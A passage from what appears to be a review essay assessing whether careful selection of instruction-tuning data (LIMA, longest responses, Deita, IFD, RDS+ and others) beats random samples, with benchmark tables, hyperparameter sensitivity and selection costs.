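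But neither the human study nor the tests with altered lengths included LIMA's model. The argument that length doesn't explain the lead over LIMA's model therefore rests on the two models writing answers of similar length, which they didn't always do. On AlpacaEval 2.0 with Llama-2-7B, the longest-response model's answers were a third longer than those of LIMA's model (an average length of 1,810 against 1,360). Its win rate was 3.16% against 2.74%, a difference of about three of the 805 prompts. The Mistral-7B results support Zhao and colleagues better, because the longest-response model beat LIMA's in direct comparisons while writing shorter answers.

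Llama-2-13B was the exception. In direct comparisons on that model, the longest responses beat the full Alpaca data and the AlpaGasus set but lost to LIMA. The MT-Bench scores make the picture messier still:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca (52,000) | 3.74 | 5.40 | 5.35 |
| AlpaGasus-style (1,000) | 3.63 | 4.70 | 6.06 |
| LIMA (1,000) | 3.95 | 5.18 | 6.18 |
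| Longest responses (1,000) | 3.96 | 5.32 | 5.80 |

On MT-Bench, LIMA and the longest responses tied on Llama-2-7B, although the longest responses had clearly won the direct comparison. MT-Bench reversed the direct comparison on the other two models, with the longest responses ahead on Llama-2-13B and LIMA ahead on Mistral-7B. A random set of 1,000 Alpaca examples scored 3.74 on Llama-2-7B, the same as the full data and slightly higher than the AlpaGasus-style set. The longest responses are a strong baseline, but Zhao and colleagues' claim that they "consistently outperform" is too strong.

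On a set of benchmarks with fixed answers, training on LIMA's data worked better than training on the longest responses. Llama-2-7B averaged 55.9 with LIMA's data, about 54 with the longest responses and 53.1 without tuning. Zhao and colleagues left out one benchmark, HellaSwag, because some of its questions use the same wikiHow articles as LIMA's training set. LIMIT's Gauntlet includes HellaSwag, which may have raised LIMA's score slightly there.

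Rewriting the responses produced much bigger gains. GPT-3.5 criticised and then rewrote each of the 1,000 longest responses, and training on the rewrites raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 3.16% to 6.00%, while the model's answers became slightly shorter. This is good evidence that a higher score doesn't require longer answers. It also suggests that improving the responses in a small set can help more than selecting the set well, at least when the pool is as flawed as Alpaca.

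### Do the training settings decide the winner?

In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) listed the hyperparameters (the settings that control training) in ten papers that trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 examples. Seven used three passes over the data, while Zhao and colleagues used fifteen. Batch sizes (the number of examples behind each update) ranged from 8 to 128, and few of the papers justified their choices.

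To see whether this matters, Moon and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's set and on the longest Alpaca responses. They used two values for each of four settings:

- a learning rate of 0.00001 or 0.00002
- a batch size of 64 or 256
- 3 or 15 passes over the data
- a cosine or linear schedule, which determines how the learning rate falls during training.

That makes 16 combinations. For each one, GPT-4o compared the two models on three test sets, with instructions to ignore length. Moon and colleagues name seven settings in which one data set came out ahead:

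| Learning rate | Batch size | Passes | Updates (approx.) | Cosine schedule | Linear schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 64 | 3 | 47 | Not named | Longest |
| 0.00001 | 256 | 3 | 12 | Longest | Longest |
| 0.00002 | 64 | 15 | 234 | Longest | Longest |
| 0.00002 | 256 | 3 | 12 | LIMA | LIMA |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the learning rate, so doubling it was enough to change the winner. This happened under both schedules, so chance is a less likely explanation, although Moon and colleagues report no repeated runs. A study that used only one of these settings could have reached either conclusion, depending on the setting.

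However, LIMA's only clear wins, in those two rows, came from poor models that had barely been trained. A thousand examples in batches of 256 give about four updates per pass, or 12 in total. Another model trained on LIMA's data, with 15 passes at the lower learning rate and a batch size of 64, beat the second-row model by 142 to 31 and the fourth-row model by 121 to 51 on the 180 prompts of the Koala test set.

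The best settings for Llama-2-7B were the higher learning rate, a batch size of 256 and 15 passes. Moon and colleagues say that under these settings the longest responses are "arguably" better than LIMA, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues. The original finding therefore holds, but it is less certain than it seemed from a single comparison. For this model, Zhao and colleagues used the lower learning rate, a linear schedule, 15 passes and a batch size of 128. These settings fall between two of the combinations that Moon and colleagues tried, neither of which is among the seven with a named winner.

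Training settings often mattered more than the choice of data. At the lower learning rate, with a batch size of 64 and a cosine schedule, a model trained on LIMA's examples for 3 passes lost to one trained for 15 by 112 to 58 on Koala. With the longest responses, the 3-pass model lost by 121 to 52. Both margins are larger than the one by which the longest responses beat LIMA in Zhao's experiment.

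No single training recipe fixes this. When Moon and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, the winner again changed with the settings. They conclude that 15 passes generally beat 3 there too, but their Koala results suggest otherwise. Against a common baseline, 15 passes did better with a batch size of 256 and 3 did better with a batch size of 64, whichever data set they used. The difference probably comes from the number of updates. About 50 worked well for Mistral, while 12 were too few and 234 too many.

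Pretraining has a similar problem. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that a slight increase in the learning rate could reverse the ranking of data sets in small test runs.

Moon and colleagues recommend trying several settings for each data set and comparing the best results. This makes training more expensive, but judging is cheap. GPT-4o's verdicts for one of their sets of Koala comparisons cost $11.25. Saving money with GPT-4o-mini may not be safe, because its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at only 0.559.

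Their advice matters even more when the data sets differ in size. Zhao and colleagues trained on the full Alpaca data for 3 passes and cut examples off at 512 tokens, but trained on the 1,000-example sets for 15 passes and allowed up to 2,048 tokens. They took these settings from earlier papers, which is reasonable, but the smaller sets may have beaten the full data partly because of the settings. Identical settings would not have solved the problem, and did not solve it for AlpaGasus, because at this batch size 3 passes means about 1,200 updates for the full data and only 23 for 1,000 examples.

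## Does careful selection beat a random sample of the same size?

Comparing sets of equal size removes much of this difficulty, because both models then get about the same number of updates. AlpaGasus and Deita each report that their selected data beat a random sample, but they tested few pools and few random draws.

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested the same methods much more widely. They used AlpaGasus-style ratings, Deita, IFD and longest-response selection to pick 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from each of four pools: Alpaca, Dolly, 88,000 examples from FLAN and 196,000 from Evol-Instruct. They trained LLaMA-7B on each selection and on three random samples of the same size.

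On length-controlled AlpacaEval, only Deita beat random selection on every pool and at every budget. IFD was the best method on Dolly at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. Diddee and Ippolito used 300 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of roughly six points, and some of these reversals are probably noise.

The rankings also changed with the benchmark. Random samples came last on MMLU but did fairly well when the average included other multiple-choice tests. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise which of two answers follows an instruction, training on the full pool beat training on any subset, selected or random. Scores on AlpacaEval barely correlated with scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify.

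Diddee and Ippolito also drew "strict random" samples, which left out every example that any of the four methods had put in its top 10,000. These samples did worse than everything else in most of the tests, so the scores carry some information. They may be more useful for excluding poor examples than for identifying the best ones, since an ordinary random sample, which includes poor examples, often matched a selected one. Length could also explain part of the result, because the strict random samples contained none of the pool's longest responses.

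At the smallest budget, each model got only about 23 updates, so some real differences may not have shown up. The AlpaGasus, IFD and longest-response models all scored between 34.3 and 35.4 on MMLU, whichever pool the examples came from.

Diddee and Ippolito's check of their AlpaGasus replication contains a mistake. They list 36.93 as AlpaGasus's published MMLU score, but in the current version of Chen and colleagues' table, that is the score of the random subset, and AlpaGasus scored 38.78. The replication scored 35.2, so it fell short by 3.6 points, not 1.7. The comparison is a poor check in any case, because the replication used 1,000 examples and AlpaGasus used 9,000.

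### What selection costs

Scoring a whole pool can cost more than training on it. These are Diddee and Ippolito's estimates, with the cost of training on the selected examples left out:

| Pool | AlpaGasus ratings | Deita selection | IFD selection | Training on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | $3.70 | $9.98 | $32.07 | $5.20 |
| Alpaca | $12.66 | $33.80 | $111.15 | $15.60 |
| FLAN | $21.46 | $57.20 | $188.20 | $28.60 |
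| Evol-Instruct | $50 | $130 | $427 | $216 |

On Alpaca, Deita's selection cost more than twice as much as training on the full dataset. AlpaGasus's selection cost less than full training for every pool, but on Alpaca, training on its 9,000 selected examples would use up nearly all of the saving.

These costs are small, and one round of scoring can be used for many models, so a reliable gain would easily justify them. They also depend on the software, as Deita's scorers took 2 minutes per 1,000 examples with vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, and 120 minutes without it.

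### Selecting from a million examples

Developers often tune on hundreds of thousands of examples from many sources, so Alpaca and Dolly are unrealistic pools to select from. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) selected 10,000 examples from two much larger pools: OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and the English part of WildChat, which has about 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT.

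They left out AlpaGasus and Deita because methods that rely on a stronger outside model cost too much at this scale. They tested six methods that need no such model, including IFD, ZIP and DiverseEvol. ZIP picks text that compresses poorly because it repeats little, and DiverseEvol keeps adding examples unlike those it already has. The table gives averages over benchmarks for reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

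| Training data | Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | Llama3-8B, WildChat | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (worst to best of five) | 51.64–54.01 | 52.79–54.35 | 57.04–59.26 | 58.52–59.55 |
| IFD | 48.69 | 53.08 | 55.13 | 57.43 |
| ZIP | 52.89 | 54.59 | 58.76 | 60.50 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.45 | 52.06 | 59.58 | 59.70 |
| Longest within clusters | 56.23 | 55.51 | 58.20 | 58.58 |
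| Whole pool | 57.17 | 54.58 | 59.73 | 61.65 |

In the random rows, chance alone could make two samples from the same pool differ by more than two points, which is as large a difference as many of the gains papers report for selection.

Xia and colleagues found that none of the six methods did significantly better than random selection, but their test could hardly have detected an improvement. It seems to have pooled scores from different benchmarks, which range from under 40 to over 80, so the differences between benchmarks hide the differences between methods. If so, a method that narrowly beat all five random runs on every benchmark would still get a p-value above 0.25, far from the usual threshold of 0.05.

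Six methods, two models and two pools make 24 comparisons, each against five random runs. A method no better than chance would beat all five runs one time in six, or in about four of the 24 comparisons. The methods did so in five, and did worse than all five random runs in ten.

IFD scored below every random run in three of its four comparisons. Xia and colleagues attribute this to its preference for short texts, as the instructions it chose from OpenHermes averaged just 42 tokens. They also grouped similar examples into clusters and took the high scorers from each, which improved most of the methods they tried it on, but none reached the random average. They conclude that diversity matters more than quality in pools like these, and that a random sample is already diverse.

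Taking long examples from each cluster worked much better on Llama3-8B, where it beat every random run on both pools. On WildChat, it also beat training on the whole pool. On Qwen2-7B, its scores fell within the range of the random runs, so Xia and colleagues' advice to select by length is well supported for only one of their two models.

Training on the whole pool beat every random sample of 10,000 examples in all four columns. The gap was widest for Llama3-8B on OpenHermes, where the whole pool scored 57.17 and the random samples averaged 53.00.

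Selection at this scale also takes a lot of computing power. DiverseEvol took five to seven days on eight A100 GPUs. Xia and colleagues gave up on another method, NUGGETS, which would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 A100s.

### Choosing examples for a particular task

AlpaGasus, Deita and IFD give each example a score without knowing what the model will be used for. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, got much better results with a method that does know. RDS+ works as follows:

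1. Take some tens or hundreds of sample questions and answers from the target task. These are the queries.
2. Run the queries and every example in the pool through the model, and turn each into a list of numbers by averaging the model's internal states.
3. For each query in turn, take the most similar example still in the pool. Keep going round the queries until the budget runs out.

Ivison and colleagues selected from a pool of 5.8 million examples, the unfiltered sources of the open data set Tülu 2. For each of seven benchmarks, they used RDS+ to select 10,000 examples and trained a separate Llama-2-7B on them. Their balanced random baseline drew equally from each source.

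| 10,000 examples from 5.8 million | GSM8K (maths) | SQuAD (reading) | AlpacaEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random | 16.5 | 78.0 | 29.0 | 41.1 |
| IFD | 13.0 | 46.6 | 44.6 | 35.8 |
| RDS+ | 33.9 | 88.5 | 53.5 | 50.5 |

IFD scored well above random selection on AlpacaEval but well below it on average, so it would have looked successful in a study that used only AlpacaEval. Ivison and colleagues suggest that training on text from GPT models, which IFD tends to select, raises AlpacaEval scores.

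The nine-point lead of RDS+ is real evidence that selection can matter, but it comes from selecting for a known task. A worked arithmetic problem is valuable for a model that will be tested on maths but nearly useless for one that will answer questions about a passage. RDS+ only has to find examples that resemble the task, whereas Deita and the others have to find examples that help with every task, and there may not be many of those. A random sample is also a weaker baseline when there is a target task, because most of its examples are about other subjects.

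RDS+'s lead shrank when one model had to do all seven tasks. With a single set of 326,000 examples, RDS+ averaged 50.9 and balanced random selection averaged 47.5. Tülu 2's own human-curated mixture of the same size scored 49.5.

The results depended heavily on the source of the queries. When Ivison and colleagues took them from WildChat instead of the target tasks, the average fell to 47.8, hardly better than random. Queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, gave 50.4 and seemed able to select generally useful data. But on the newer Tülu 3 pool with Llama 3.1 8B, they gave only 67.3, far below the 74.7 of balanced random selection, while queries from the target tasks gave 76.1.

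RDS+ has to process the whole pool before training starts. Ivison and colleagues estimate that this computation is worthwhile only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more. For smaller selections, it is better to use the same computing power to train on more random examples.

Even targeted selection proved less dependable in later work than these results suggest. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., ICML 2026) compared several targeted methods at budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples. One was LESS, which selects examples that would change the model's parameters in the same direction as the queries would. With Llama-2-7B and a pool of Tülu 2 data, LESS did best on three of five tasks and RDS+ on one. Random samples often matched or beat popular methods, especially at larger budgets, and the ranking changed again with a newer pool.

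Nayak and colleagues also checked whether similarity to the queries predicts good training data. They sorted the pool into ten bands by distance from the queries and trained on 500 examples from each. When they measured distance with LESS, closer bands reliably gave a lower loss on the queries. With RDS+, they often didn't, and on BBH the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

They also prove an upper limit on how much targeted selection can gain over random selection. The main term that depends on the budget $B$ is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions used to represent each example. This agrees with the finding that gains fade as budgets grow, but it doesn't explain how fast they fade, because with $d = 8192$, the value in their experiments, the term shrinks by less than 0.04% between 500 and 10,000 examples. They point out that the effective number of dimensions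 may be much lower. The proof also assumes a convex training loss, which language models don't have.

### Gains over random selection in 2026

Several papers from 2026 report gains over random selection without a target task. In each case the authors were testing a method of their own. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, represent each example by a small number of active features out of thousands, and pick examples that add features the set still lacks. They weight the examples by Deita's quality score and set quotas for length, because they found that the scorer favours shorter examples. They selected 50,000 examples from the 939,000 in Tülu 3 and trained three sizes of Qwen3:

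| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.33 | 55.54 | 57.33 |
| Deita | 44.10 | 55.18 | 57.72 |
| IFD | 44.34 | 56.62 | 60.18 |
| H-MSAE | 46.31 | 58.18 | 61.61 |
| Whole pool | 44.68 | 57.15 | 56.51 |

H-MSAE beat random selection by almost three points at the two smaller model sizes. The larger gap at 8B is less convincing because the random baseline there seems to have been a bad run. The 8B model trained on random data scored 70.43 on GSM8K and 66.74 on MMLU, lower than the 4B model trained on random data (83.47 and 71.68).

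The table also provides an independent test of Deita, which performed about as well as random selection at all three sizes. Deita lost to random selection on AlpacaEval at two of them, although Diddee and Ippolito had found it reliable on that benchmark. IFD did well here after failing on OpenHermes and the Tülu 2 pool. Tülu 3 had already been carefully curated, so it may contain fewer of the very short examples that IFD tends to select.

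Cui and colleagues' selection took 7 hours 22 minutes on one GPU, compared with 11 hours 38 minutes for Deita. MIG, the strongest competing method at the 8B model size, took more than 36 hours.

*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer each instruction five times and favours instructions whose answers differ most. Llama3-8B-Instruct averaged 50.85 when trained on 10,000 examples selected this way from a version of Alpaca with GPT-4 responses, compared with 46.06 for random selection and 47.15 for the whole pool. These scores are averages of five runs. The method also beat random selection on two other pools and with a second model.

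However, the method's score depends heavily on how many clusters it sorts the pool into before selecting. It uses 1,000, and with 500 or 2,000 the score fell to 46.23 or 45.91, about the same as random selection. The base models had also already been instruction-tuned, so the best subset may simply be the one that does the least damage.

Two other papers offer less evidence on this question. In its main tests, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compares its method with the full data but not with random samples. Its medical test does include a random sample. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.33 on medical MMLU questions with a selected 30% of the data, 45.67 with a random 30%, and 71.33 with all of it. The 26-point gap between the random sample and the full data is odd, so something may have gone wrong with the random baseline. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*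 (2025) reports that random subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the official Alpaca model, which at least shows that a random sample is not always enough.

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) suggest why random samples do well. They tested five scores meant to find difficult examples, and these often lost to random selection on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They argue that difficult examples come from a narrow part of the pool, while a random sample covers all of it. Subsets whose mix of clusters was closer to the pool's gave better accuracy, with absolute correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. But those figures combine subsets of 1% to 75% of the pool. A larger subset resembles the pool more and also provides more training, so size alone would produce some of the correlation.

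Pandia and colleagues' own method divides the pool into as many clusters as there are examples to select, then takes one example from each. It did about as well as random selection on the multiple-choice sets. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which mixes many subjects, it beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied one and lost three. An advantage on a varied pool is plausible, since a small random sample can miss parts of it, but they overstate the result when they say their method outperformed all the others.

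### Small sets for reasoning

*LIMO* (2025) extends LIMA's argument to reasoning data, where each example includes a long worked solution. It reports that a model trained on 817 examples, about 1% of the data used for earlier fine-tuned models, scored 57.1% on AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, and 94.8% on the MATH benchmark. The proposed explanation resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, applied to reasoning. LIMO's main comparison is with models trained on other, larger data sets, so it supports the claim that a small set can be enough but doesn't show that careful selection beats a random sample of the same size.

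*s1* (2025) comes closer to a fair test of selection. It chose 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. On AIME, training on this set worked clearly better than training on a random 1,000, the longest 1,000 or a set chosen for variety alone, and almost as well as training on all 59,000. However, one year's AIME has only 30 problems, so getting three more right by chance raises the score by ten percentage points.

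More reasoning data can still help. In *Z1* (2025), a model trained on 107,000 examples scored 53.1 on average, while one trained on a random 64,000 of them scored 50.1. The model with more data probably also trained for more steps, which could explain some of the difference.
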